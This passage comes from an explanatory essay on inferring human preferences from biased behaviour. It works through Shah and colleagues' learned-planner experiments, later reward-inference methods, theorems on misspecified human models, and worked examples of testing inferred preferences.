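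The restaurant model's list of biases also omits the planning fallacy, which Shah and colleagues illustrate with a graduate student's late paper. The model could explain one late paper by a false belief about how long the work would take. But its agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so a student who had already missed ten deadlines should have learned to start earlier. The learner would have to attribute the eleventh late paper to noise, impatience, or the student not much minding being late.

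## Learning the whole decision process with a neural network

A model limited to a list of biases cannot explain the graduate student's eleventh late paper very well if the list omits the planning fallacy. Shah and colleagues tried to do without a list. They used a neural network as the planner and trained it on behaviour, so that it could learn biases nobody had named.

Their planner takes two inputs. One is a reward function R, and the other is a world model w, which contains the map, the possible actions and what each action does. The output is a policy:

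f_θ(w, R) = π

where θ stands for the network's weights. The network has to be *differentiable*, which means that a computer can calculate how a tiny change to any weight, or to any reward, would alter the policy. *Gradient descent*, the standard way of training neural networks, uses this to make many small changes, each of which brings the predicted policy closer to the observed one. Since it can adjust rewards as well as weights, the same procedure can fit both parts of a decomposition.

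### A network that plans

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built a planning method called *value iteration* into a neural network. Value iteration finds the value of every state by repeating one calculation:

V_{n+1}(s) = max_a [R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) V_n(s′)]

For example, a corridor might have a reward of 10 at one end, where the task stops, and a discount factor γ of 0.9. After one round, only the end square has a value, which is 10. After two rounds, the square next to it is worth 9, and after three, the next one along is worth 8.1. Each round extends the values one square further from the reward.

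On a map divided into squares, a round of value iteration is the same calculation as a layer of an image-recognition network. The layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the map and computes a weighted sum over the squares around each position. Each action has its own filter, and the filter's sum at a square is the value of taking that action there. Taking the largest sum at each square completes the round, so ten layers perform ten rounds.

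The filter weights are discounted probabilities of where an action leads. If a step to the right works 80 percent of the time and otherwise slips up or down, and γ is 0.95, the correct filter for that action puts 0.76 on the square to the right and 0.095 on each of the squares above and below it. Because the network learns its weights from data, it can also learn incorrect ones. With weights of 0.91 and 0.02, it would plan like an overconfident person, as though steps almost never slipped.

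### Fitting the planner, the rewards, or both

Shah and colleagues use three training operations, all of which reduce the mismatch between the predicted policies and the observed ones:

- *Train the planner*: keep the rewards fixed and adjust the weights.
- *Train the reward*: keep the planner fixed and adjust the rewards.
- *Train jointly*: adjust both at once.

Their Algorithm 1 needs some tasks with known rewards. It trains the planner on those tasks, freezes it, and then learns the rewards for the remaining tasks. Algorithm 2 uses no known rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first generates random worlds and reward functions, computes optimal behaviour in them, and trains the planner to imitate that behaviour. It then keeps the planner fixed while it makes a first estimate of the demonstrator's rewards. Finally, it trains the planner and the rewards jointly,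 so that the planner can depart from optimality to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

A small example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the planner has a single weight θ, and r is how much more a person values smoking than abstaining. The log-odds of smoking are θr, so a negative θ describes someone who tends to do the opposite of what they want. In Algorithm 1, if the learner knows that r is 1 in a task where the log-odds are 2, training the planner gives θ = 2. Training the reward in another task, where the log-odds are 3, then gives r = 1.5.

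Suppose the learner observes log-odds of 2 and has to infer both θ and r. Joint training in tiny steps from θ = 1 and r = 0 ends at about θ = 1.6 and r = 1.25. Starting from θ = −1 instead leads to about θ = −1.6 and r = −1.25, which fits the behaviour equally well but reverses the person's inferred preference. Algorithm 2 therefore relies on θ having the correct sign at the start of joint training.

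Starting from an optimal planner is a rather crude way to express an assumption, as Daniel Filan pointed out when he interviewed Shah on AXRP. How strongly it constrains the result depends on how long training runs and how large its steps are. In the miniature version, changing the planner ten times more slowly than the reward moves the first answer to θ = 1.14 and r = 1.75. Shah said this was simply the first approach that occurred to him. He agreed that penalising the planner for moving away from the optimal weights would probably be better, because it would be easier to control.

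Both algorithms also assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar worlds. Shah admitted that he couldn't define this formally, since a single planner could contain a separate rule for every map. In the code, the assumption amounts to using one network for all the worlds and relying on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. A small penalty on large weights also favours simple functions.

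### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on randomly generated grids of 14 by 14 squares, with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Each demonstrator could step in four directions or stay put, and steps sometimes slipped sideways. One demonstrator planned optimally, and five each had a different bias: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, myopia, overconfidence or underconfidence. The overconfident one walked close to heavy penalties because it underestimated the risk of slipping, and the underconfident one took long detours around them. The researchers also tested a noisy version of each, for twelve demonstrators in total.

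For each demonstrator, the learner was given 8,000 policies, each from a different world. Algorithm 1 received the rewards for 7,000 of these worlds and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 received no rewards for them, but also trained on 7,000 simulated policies from an optimal agent. The researchers ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds. The network performed ten rounds of value iteration.

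They scored each inferred reward function by computing the best policy for it with an exact planner, then measuring the true reward that policy earned as a percentage of the most any policy could earn. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal agent or a noisily rational one, froze it, and used it to infer rewards. They also compared against an exact planner, a smoothed form of value iteration that involves no learning.

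The table's first three columns of figures show the percentage of the possible reward. The last shows how many of the demonstrator's actions the learner predicted in new worlds with the same rewards but different walls. The figures split by noise and the averages for predicted actions are averages of the paper's figures for individual demonstrators.

| Planner | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve | Actions predicted |
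|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 | 59 |
| Network, assumed noisily rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 | 59 |
| Network, learned from known rewards (Algorithm 1) | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 60 |
| Network, trained jointly from an optimal start (Algorithm 2) | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 | 61 |
| Network, trained jointly from a random start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 69 |
| Exact planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 | 24 |

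### What the network learned about bias

On average, both algorithms beat both fixed assumptions, as Shah and colleagues had predicted. Their advantage looks smaller when the results are split by noise. On demonstrators without noise, assuming optimality did as well as learning the planner. On noisy demonstrators, assuming noisy rationality came within a point of Algorithm 2.

A learner that knew only whether the demonstrator was noisy, and picked the matching assumption, would average 85.7 percent, against 86.4 percent for Algorithm 2. Joint training therefore seems to have learned mainly that some demonstrators were noisy, which is useful but already accounted for by assuming noisy rationality.

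Algorithm 1 did better, with 89.5 percent, and almost all of its advantage over this hypothetical learner came from two demonstrators, the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated discounters. For these it recovered 98.5 and 98.8 percent, whereas assuming noisy rationality recovered 77.3 and 74.5. Over the other ten demonstrators, Algorithm 1 averaged 87.7 percent and the hypothetical learner 87.6. The results for the two discounters are the paper's best evidence that a network can learn a systematic bias nobody has described to it and then correct for it. Even so, Shah told AXRP that he had expected known rewards to help much more.

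The other biases made little difference to how well the rewards could be inferred. Without noise, assuming optimality scored 87.3 percent on the optimal demonstrator and between 82.8 and 88.0 percent on the five biased ones. Shah explained that the score depends mostly on finding the single best square, since a good policy goes there and stays, perhaps collecting smaller rewards on the way.

The learner also saw what the demonstrator would do from every square. A myopic agent that would never find the best square from across the map still walks to it from three squares away, which reveals its location. An observer of real people seldom sees what they would do from every starting point, so biases could make preferences harder to infer in practice than in this benchmark.

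### Accurate predictions and useless rewards

Joint training from a random start recovered 2.6 percent of the reward. It had to fail, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function produces the same behaviour, so the two pairs can't be distinguished from behaviour alone. The score is close to zero because rewards and penalties in these worlds roughly balance, so optimising an arbitrary reward function earns about nothing on average.

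The same version predicted actions best for all twelve demonstrators. For the optimal one, it got 72.4 percent of actions right in the new worlds, compared with 63.6 percent for Algorithm 2. Nothing in its training required the numbers on the reward map to represent what the demonstrator wanted. The planner only had to be able to use them to predict where the demonstrator would go, so they could follow any convention the planner had learned. For example, the map could put its lowest number on the best square if the planner headed for the lowest number. The convention still worked in the new worlds because only the walls had moved.

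Algorithm 1 had less freedom to fit the behaviour. Its planner learned from the true rewards and then stayed fixed, so the algorithm had to fit every later action using rewards of the same kind. The planner in Algorithm 2 could change, but it stayed near ordinary planning, where it started, because gradient descent finds improvements close to its starting point.

Oddly, joint training from a random start scores 2.6 percent, with the same margin of error, for each of the twelve demonstrators. Either the best square on the inferred map depended only on the random starting values and not on the demonstrator, or the table contains a mistake.

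The exact planner, by contrast, recovered 98.1 percent of the optimal demonstrator's reward but predicted only 25.7 percent of its actions, compared with 20 percent for guessing among five actions. Several actions are often equally good, which lowers every method's accuracy but does not explain a gap this large. A researcher who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one with useless rewards, even though the exact planner came closest to what this demonstrator wanted.

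### Whether the approximation costs more than it gains

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. As evidence, they cite results for the optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner scored 98.1 percent, Algorithm 1 scored 86.9 and Algorithm 2 scored 86.2. The last figure is a slip, though too small to affect the argument. Their full results give 88.5 for joint training, and 86.2 matches a variant that alternates between training the planner and training the rewards.

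The loss in accuracy from the approximation is clearest when only the planner changes. A network trained to plan optimally scored 87.3 percent on the optimal demonstrator, about 11 points below the exact planner. The exact planner also did better on the five biased demonstrators without noise, although it had the wrong model for all of them. For example, it scored 96.1 percent on the naive discounter, compared with 91.1 percent for Algorithm 1.

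The result reverses when the demonstrator is noisy: the exact planner recovered 8.7 percent of the reward from the noisily rational demonstrator and the same from the noisy overconfident one. Its average over all twelve demonstrators was 71.9 percent, well below the averages for both algorithms. The network that assumed optimality did about as badly on the noisily rational demonstrator, at 8.5 percent, so the likely cause is the assumption that the demonstrator rarely makes mistakes, which turns mistakes into evidence of preference.

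The claim therefore holds for systematic bias in these worlds. Learning the planner gained at most about four points on average over a sensible assumption about noise, while the approximation lowered scores by roughly nine points on demonstrators without noise. But an exact planner with a mistaken model does not generally beat a learned one, because a mistake about noise reduced the exact planner's score far more than any approximation did. The experiments do not include an exact planner with the right level of noise, which might have beaten everything else.

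Some of the loss came from this particular network. Shah recalled on AXRP that he couldn't understand why training went so badly, so he tried to work out by hand which weights would reproduce value iteration, and found that his network could not express it. Adding one more layer to the part that processes rewards fixed this and also improved the trained versions. He also thought that his network performed too few rounds to plan optimally in every world. Better planners would help, but for the near future Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases.

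### From simulated demonstrators to people

Shah and colleagues name two main limits. First, all their demonstrators were simulated, which gave them true rewards to check against and thousands of policies that would have been hard to collect from people. Second, they assume that a person has the same bias in every task, which they call a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of problem.

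Filan also objected that the network receives an accurate map, so any error has to arise in how it plans. Many of the biases that psychologists study are misunderstandings of the world, and it seems unlikely that people have an accurate model and then distort it. Shah replied that a planner can include the distortion, and his network could learn a distorted model of what actions do. But it applied the same distortion to every world, whereas a person might misjudge one situation and understand the next.

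Algorithm 1 would also need many tasks in which someone knows what a real person wants. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. To someone who maximises expected utility, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, because they double the chance of winning the same prize. Dollars lack this property, since a second dollar may be worth less than the first. Each extra ticket adds the same value until the person holds them all. The method also assumes that people treat probabilities correctly, which the people being studied may not do.

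By the 2020 interview, Shah had lost much of his enthusiasm for the approach. He had begun the work believing that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function, so people had to give it the right one. He now said he would not bet on the paper mattering for the alignment of very capable AI. He still thought that AI systems should infer people's preferences, but he expected watching behaviour to supply much less than a fifth of what the systems needed. He gave the example of an assistant asked to design a city, which would read about urban planning, survey the future residents, and check its plans with the person who asked.

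### Going straight from behaviour to rewards

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses known rewards, as Algorithm 1 does, but leaves out the planner. It trains a network on pairs of behaviour and reward function to infer rewards directly from behaviour.

Their training minimises squared error, so the network does best by outputting an average. Suppose the training data contain many people who behave exactly like the smoker. For 80 percent of them a cigarette is worth −2, and for the other 20 percent it is worth 3. The network should then output −1, and a machine that maximised this would withhold the cigarette, which is the best policy for the group on average but the wrong one for a fifth of its members.

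Schwarzer and colleagues prove a general version of this. With unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect training, the inferred rewards approach the average true rewards among people who behave in the observed way. The policy that is best for this average also has the highest expected true reward, so no other method could do better with the same information. The proof requires the new people to come from the same population as the training data, so it gives no guarantee when a network trained on overconfident people is used on underconfident ones.

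They also reran Shah and colleagues' benchmark, using 5,000 worlds for training, 2,000 to decide when to stop training, and 1,000 for the test. Their network scored close to the maximum on every kind of demonstrator, and matched or beat Algorithm 1 on all of them. They suspect that Algorithm 1 is held back because it has to solve two hard problems, first imitating the demonstrator with a value iteration network and then searching backwards through that network for the rewards. If they are right, Algorithm 1 was limited by its planner and not by a lack of information in the known rewards.

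A second set of experiments used a simulated robot arm. In one, the arm was supposed to reach a target, but the demonstrator circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace. Arms trained with ordinary imitation methods ended up further from the target than they had started. On a scale where 0 means no closer than at the start and 1 means at the target, the new method scored 0.93 and a robot trained on the true reward scored 0.96.

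This demonstrator resembles the anti-greedy planner. The network could infer the right target only because the training data paired such behaviour with the correct targets.

In a harder task, the robot had to pick up an object and put it somewhere. The demonstrator gestured towards the destination without touching the object, but the robot scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 with the true reward. A learner that assumed noisy rationality would have to treat the gesture as a failed attempt to move the object, which few people would do.

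The method needs a lot of labelled data. These scores required 1,280 tasks, each with 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the score for the circling demonstrator fell to 0.50, and on a pick-and-place version of that test it fell to 0.02. When the labels did not cover every region the robot might explore, the inferred reward was sometimes wrong there, and the robot exploited the error.

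The method separates preference from bias in one important sense, because it can output rewards that contradict what the behaviour appears to aim at. But it doesn't identify the bias, and the separation comes entirely from the reward labels. Programmers know a robot arm's reward because they write it, whereas labels for the smoker would require already knowing what a great many similar smokers want. All the demonstrators were again simulated, and Schwarzer and colleagues leave for later work the case where people must estimate the rewards.

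### Better planning networks

Other researchers have focused on making the planner itself more accurate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, found that the original design never reached the goal in 15-by-15 mazes when the shortest path took more than 30 steps. These mazes are only slightly larger than Shah and colleagues' worlds.

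They traced the failure to two causes. The original network uses the same filters everywhere on the map, so it has trouble representing a step that works in an open square but fails next to a wall. Their version uses the map to calculate separate filters for each square. The original also becomes hard to train when it has many layers, because the training signal fades on its way back through them. They therefore apply the signal directly to intermediate layers that are already deep enough to reach the goal. With 5,000 layers, the new network solved 89 percent of 100-by-100 mazes whose shortest path took between 1,200 and 1,800 steps.

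An earlier paper, *Highway Value Iteration Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), made it possible to train networks with hundreds of layers by adding connections that skip layers. In mazes of 35 by 35 squares with paths of 200 to 300 steps, its network succeeded 54 percent of the time, while the 2016 network always failed and the newer one almost always succeeded.

These networks could reduce the 11-point loss that Shah and colleagues measured. But the newer one learned from optimal paths, so it learned to plan correctly rather than to plan as a particular person does. Its training also uses the length of the shortest path to the goal, and a biased person may take another path or never arrive. A better network would still need known rewards or an assumption of near-optimality. If it were trained jointly with the rewards from a random start, it could still develop its own encoding of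 the rewards, and perhaps predict people even more accurately by using it.

### Models trained on human choices

Some researchers have taken the first step of Algorithm 1 with real people, although on a smaller scale. Reddy and colleagues inferred what Lunar Lander players believed about the game from tasks with known goals, and Schwarzer and colleagues cite several other studies that used human demonstrations in this way. Those studies estimated particular features of a person, such as how noisy their choices were, and took the rest of the planner as given. This needs less data than learning a whole planner and leaves fewer ways to mistake a preference for part of the planner.

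Large models of human choice go to the other extreme. Centaur (2025), a large language model trained on people's choices in psychological experiments, predicts what a person will choose in a situation described in words. In the terms used here, it is a model of the policy, and a perfect version would be Christiano's lookup table. It reproduces people's biases to the extent that it predicts their choices well, but its output doesn't distinguish biases from preferences.

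Such a model could still be used as a component in preference inference. Many experiments tell people how much each option pays, and these payments could be treated as known rewards. A researcher could change the payments in the description to see how the model's predictions depend on rewards, which is the information a planner contains. The researcher could then work backwards from a real person's choices to the payments that would best explain them, as Algorithm 1 does.

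This would work only if the participants wanted the payments and little else. If some of them also wanted to finish quickly or please the experimenter, the model would learn those wants as part of how people plan, and anyone using it would later discount them as bias. People would also have to plan the same way outside the laboratory, where an experimenter can't set how much a smoker values being healthy at sixty the way they can set how many points a button is worth.

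## Testing whether the inferred preferences are right

Researchers usually test a fitted model by checking how well it predicts held-out behaviour, meaning actions not used to fit it. When a planner p and a reward function R are fitted together, this tests only the combination. The pair (−p, −R) passes whenever (p, R) does, even though −R reverses the preferences in R. In Shah and colleagues' simulated worlds, the version that predicted actions best inferred rewards that were almost useless.

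A wrong explanation can even score higher on this test than the correct one, as Steinhardt and Evans (2017) point out in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They imagine a person who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but it has to represent a long plan, and two small errors in that plan would reduce its score to 98.

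Scoring each model by the probabilities it assigns does not remove the problem. Suppose the wrong model assigns boring work a probability of 99 percent every day. The goal model scores better over the 100 days only if it assigns the person's actual behaviour a probability of at least about 95 percent a day.

Offering the person a shortcut to the goal would expose the wrong model, because it predicts that the person will carry on with the boring work. Other errors are harder to expose. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. Offering him the treatment would therefore not show whether he values smoking.

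A misspecified model can also produce confident inferences very quickly. In another of their examples, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work has a utility of −1 for her and later brings a reward R, which shrinks very slightly each day she waits. A rational person would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the ninth. One learner infers R and the noise in her choices, and another also allows for hyperbolic discounting. After six days of waiting, the first learner assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1. When Alice finally does the work, this learner attributes the whole sequence to heavy noise, and its estimate of R returns to roughly where it began. The learner that allows for discounting never assigns a high probability to R being that low.

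A person who cares about a task can still put it off. Suppose k = 1 and the reward arrives one day after the work. Working today is then worth −1 + R/2 to Alice, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + R/3. If R is 2.5, the values are 0.25 and 0.33, so a naive Alice puts the work off every day until the last, when she does it because 0.25 is better than nothing. A machine that relied on the first learner after six days would advise her to drop a task whose reward is two and a half times the effort it takes.

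### How far a slightly wrong model can mislead

No model of a person is perfect, so we need to know how much error in the inferred reward an error in the model can cause. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their learner assumes a model π̃ of how a person with reward parameters θ behaves, and chooses the parameters θ̃ that make the observed actions most probable. The person actually follows π*, with true parameters θ*. Hong and colleagues measure the gap between π* and π̃ by the *KL divergence*, the average difference between the log-probabilities that the two give to the person's actions.

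The discouraging result is Theorem 2. Take any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any ε > 0. There is a person whose divergence from the model is below ε in every state and for every reward, and whose most probable actions are exactly the ones observed, but for whom

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ sup ‖θ − θ′‖²

The right side is half the largest squared distance between any two possible sets of parameters.

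In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. This person's θ is close to 0, but they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. A learner that sees them choose 1 infers that θ is close to 1. The interval is so narrow that the person rarely picks a number from it, so the divergence stays small and a representative sample of choices would rarely include the misleading one. Hong and colleagues call the example adversarial and think it is unlikely to arise in practice.

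Their encouraging result, Theorem 3, requires π* and π̃ to be *strongly log-concave*. This means that as the reward parameters vary, the log-probability of each action curves downwards at a rate of at least some c > 0. Under this condition,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E_s[KL(π*(·|s; θ*) ‖ π̃(·|s; θ*))]

The left side averages over data sets, and the right side averages over the states the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error. The theorem also assumes that one set of parameters fits the data best, which excludes the ambiguity that shaping and unknown planners create.

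Log-concavity implies that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it cannot become more attractive again as the reward rises further. This seems natural for someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla, but it fails in a simple three-by-three grid that Hong and colleagues also give. In that grid, going up is best when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

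Even when the condition holds, c may be small. For a noisily rational choice between two options with α = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either option. It is 0.25 for someone evenly split, but only 0.0475 for the smoker who has a cigarette on 95 mornings out of 100. If the possible rewards include the smoker's reward, the bound on the squared error is at least 42 times the divergence.

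Corollary 5 bounds the divergence when the model is wrong only about the discount factor:

E_s[KL(π* ‖ π̃)] ≤ 2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors near 0.98, this bound falls to 0.01 only if the two factors differ by no more than about 0.0000004. Corollary 4 gives a similar bound for false beliefs about what actions do. Both bounds show that the divergence shrinks as the model improves, but they are too loose to guarantee that a particular model is accurate enough.

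The experiments are better evidence that small errors in modelling people need not cause large errors in the inferred preferences. In three gridworlds, simulated people could head past lava for a distant goal or stop at a nearer place worth 1. Each move had a 30 percent chance of going in the wrong direction. Some people underestimated this risk and others discounted too steeply, but the learner inferred the goal's value on the assumption that they did neither. The error in the inferred value grew at most in proportion to the divergence. The same was true in Lunar Lander, where the learner inferred the landing pad's position from simulated pilots who misjudged the thrusters or were still learning to fly.

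Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing the game and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-optimal flying got the pad's position wrong, but its errors shrank as the researchers mixed more of the human policy into its model.

This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number. The better models of the players also came from mixing in the policy that the learner was supposed to model, so this shows that a better model helps but not how to get one.

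### Which errors a learner can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take a more abstract approach. Let f be the planner that the learner assumes and g the person's real one. Suppose also that we have decided when two reward functions are equivalent. Then f is *robust to misspecification* with g if four conditions hold:

- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
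- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
- f can produce every policy that g can produce.
- f and g are different.

The first condition guarantees that the learner's answer is equivalent to the truth, and the second guarantees this when the model is correct. Skalse and Abate use two kinds of equivalence: having the same optimal policies, and ranking all policies in the same order.

Their Theorem 3.1 covers planners that give every action some probability and the optimal actions the highest probability. Suppose f is such a planner and, like noisy rationality, can produce every policy in which all actions have positive probability. Then f is robust to g in the first sense exactly when g is a different planner of the same kind. For example, if a person picks the best of three dishes 50 percent of the time, the second best 10 percent and the worst 40 percent, a learner that assumes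 noisy rationality will correctly identify the best dish but rank the other two the wrong way round. A present-biased person who usually picks a worse option doesn't fit this kind of planner, so the learner has no guarantee of identifying the best option.

Noisy rationality is robust in the stronger sense, preserving the whole ranking, only to a wrong precision α (Theorem 3.2). Likewise, the maximum causal entropy model is robust in this sense only to a wrong noise parameter (Theorem 3.4). A model of perfect optimality is not robust to any misspecification (Theorem 3.3).

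Theorem 3.7 shows that if potential shaping doesn't affect a planner's policies, then in every environment where actions affect what happens next, the planner is not robust to a wrong discount factor. The planner is also not robust to wrong *dynamics* (the probabilities of where each action leads) if its policies stay the same when reward is moved between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Both conditions hold for all the standard planners.

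| What the noisily rational model gets wrong | Guarantees the same optimal policies | Guarantees the same ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Precision α | Yes | Yes |
| Other action probabilities, with the best actions still the most frequent | Yes | No |
| Which action is the most frequent, because of a bias | No | No |
| Discount factor | No | No |
| Dynamics | No | No |

These results do not distinguish a slightly wrong reward function from a completely wrong one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore replace equivalence with a distance between reward functions. To calculate it, they remove the parts of each reward function that don't affect how policies rank, scale what is left to a standard size, and halve the distance between the two resulting functions. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions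 rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A planner f is *ε-robust* to g if it meets the four conditions with "at most ε apart" in place of "equivalent".

Theorem 2 of this paper shows that a planner is ε-robust to every change of size up to δ that turns its policies into others it could produce, exactly when reward functions more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart. Theorem 3 shows that if the possible rewards include every reward function of some fixed size, no continuous planner has this property for any ε below 1 or δ above 0. Noisy rationality is continuous, because small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour.

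The distance between two reward functions depends on the direction of an error, not on how much the person cares. With α = 1, someone who values a cigarette at 0.001 smokes 50.025 percent of the time, and someone who values it at −0.001 smokes 49.975 percent of the time. Their behaviour is almost identical, yet the distance between their reward functions is 1. A machine that confused these two people would make each of them worse off by only 0.001 per cigarette.

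Theorem 4 shows that if the learner assumes a discount factor γ₁ that differs even slightly from the person's, γ₂, a planner unaffected by reward shaping is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. Theorem 5 gives the same result for errors in the assumed dynamics when the planner is unaffected by moving reward between outcomes. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as a very large distance.

Their conclusion, that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors, seems to contradict the results of Hong and colleagues, but both can be right. Suppose enrolling on a course gives a person a reward of −94 now and 100 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.95, enrolling is worth −94 + 95 = 1. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers from the same behaviour that enrolling is worth 1 at 0.9, when the true rewards make it worth −94 + 90 = −4. If the rewards had been −8.5 and 10, the true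 value at 0.9 would have been 0.5, and the learner would at least have had the right sign.

The closer the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the larger the cancelling rewards must be to reverse the advice. If the learner assumed 0.949, the benefit would have to exceed 1,000. Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size, while the bounds in Hong and colleagues' corollaries depend on R_max. A justified limit on how large the rewards are, or on which rewards are possible, therefore gives more reason for optimism. Skalse and Abate also suggest restricting the possible rewards, but warn that the true ones must remain among them.

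### Choosing between a fixed model and a learned one

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that neither adding findings from psychology nor learning the model of human behaviour from data will realistically remove every error. Assuming a single fixed planner leaves relatively few reward functions that fit the behaviour, but they may all be wrong. A larger family of planners is more likely to contain the true one, but it leaves more combinations of planner and reward function that fit equally well.

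In the example of Alice's nine days, allowing for discounting prevented a confident mistake but left the learner uncertain about how much she cared.

A fixed model is better when the task is narrow, data are scarce and independent evidence supports the model. It is also better when people make mistakes but still choose the best action more often than any other, because Theorem 3.1 then guarantees the right optimal policies even if the model assumes the wrong form of noise. A jointly learned model is better when a bias could plausibly make a worse action the most frequent, and when known rewards or varied environments can narrow down the extra candidate explanations. Without such data, joint learning may still help show how uncertain the answer is, if the learner reports a range of rewards instead of a single best fit.

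### Five tests and a skipped meal

The following tests run from the cheapest to the most demanding. The first two need no new behaviour from the person.

| Test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Fit the model to simulated people with known rewards and biases | The model predicts well but does not recover the true values |
| Refit the real data with different priors | The recommended action changes |
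| Try tasks in which the researcher knows the reward | The learner infers a goal the person did not have |
| Change the environment so that rival explanations predict different behaviour | A rival predicts the new behaviour better |
| Ask the person | The person rejects the inferred preference, even after reflection |

Suppose Maya plans to cook every evening but eats a snack instead on 65 percent of evenings. The snack is worth 1 to her and is available at once, while the meal takes an hour. We ignore ordinary discounting over the hour and assume that α is 4. If β is 0.6 and the meal is worth 1.4, her log-odds of choosing the snack are 4(1 − 0.6 × 1.4) = 0.64, which gives 65 percent. But Maya may have no bias and just like the snack better. If the meal is worth 0.84 to her, the log-odds are the same. Or she may be unbiased and value the meal at 1.4, but overestimate the cooking time so much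 that she expects the meal to be worth only 0.84.

A researcher who simulated Maya's evenings would find the problem before looking at her real data. However many evenings they simulated, the fit would recover only the product of β and the meal's value, 0.84, not either number separately. Even if it had recovered both, that would have shown only that the method works on people like the simulated ones, so it is also worth simulating people with biases that the model leaves out, as Hong and colleagues did.

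Changing the prior shows how much this ambiguity matters. Suppose false beliefs are ruled out, the prior for the meal's value is uniform from 0 to 3, and the evenings have fixed the product at 0.84. If the prior for β is uniform from 0.5 to 1, the probability that Maya prefers the meal is 75 percent. Raising the lower limit for β to 0.8 reduces that probability to 22 percent. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so any advice based on it would depend on the prior.

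A task with a known reward can test whether Maya holds the false belief. The researcher could pay her for an accurate estimate of how long the meal takes to cook. If she gives the right time, a false belief probably doesn't explain her behaviour. Lunar Lander is a more general test of this kind, because the researchers know where the pad is and can check whether the learner finds it.

To separate present bias from a liking for snacks, the researcher can let Maya order tomorrow's food in advance. She should order at her usual snack time, when she is just as hungry, because otherwise projection bias could explain a difference. Both options now lie in the future, so present bias would discount them equally. Her log-odds of ordering the snack would then be 4 × 0.6 × (1 − 1.4) = −0.96, a probability of 28 percent. If she just likes snacks better, the probability stays at 65 percent. Out of 20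 orders, we would expect about six snacks if she has present bias and about 13 if she likes snacks better.

Suppose she orders six. Her choices clearly depend on when she makes them, but this doesn't show which ones to trust. Maya might order meals because ordering a snack a day ahead makes her feel guilty. Even if Maya prefers snacks, she will also order snacks 28 percent of the time if guilt adds 0.40 to a meal's apparent value when she orders.

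The remaining test is to ask Maya, and by this stage the researcher can ask whether she would like help sticking to her orders, which is easier to answer than what she really values. Steinhardt and Evans mention the common premise that people's decisions reflect their values better when they have thought for longer, consulted experts or tried the options first, so Maya could spend a week with each arrangement before answering. This still requires a normative assumption about how much reflection is enough, and Steinhardt and Evans say that it remains difficult to turn such ideas into safe, practical algorithms. If Maya says that she would like help but also admits to the guilt, the researcher still can't rule out either reward function.

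### Acting when several rewards survive

A machine in this position can remain uncertain, ask more questions, or look for actions that are acceptable under every reward function that has not been ruled out. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) study almost the same conflict in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Inferring her preference from what she says gives high confidence that she wants toast, while inferring it from what she does gives high confidence that she wants cake, so at least one of the two inference models must be misspecified.

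Multiplying the two sets of probabilities, as one would under Bayes' rule for independent evidence, can give a strange answer. Suppose the first learner gives toast 98 percent, cake 0.01 percent and "no food at all" 1.99 percent, and the second gives the same figures with toast and cake swapped. If the three possibilities were equally likely at first, the combined probability that Alice wants no food is 67 percent, although each learner gave it less than 2 percent.

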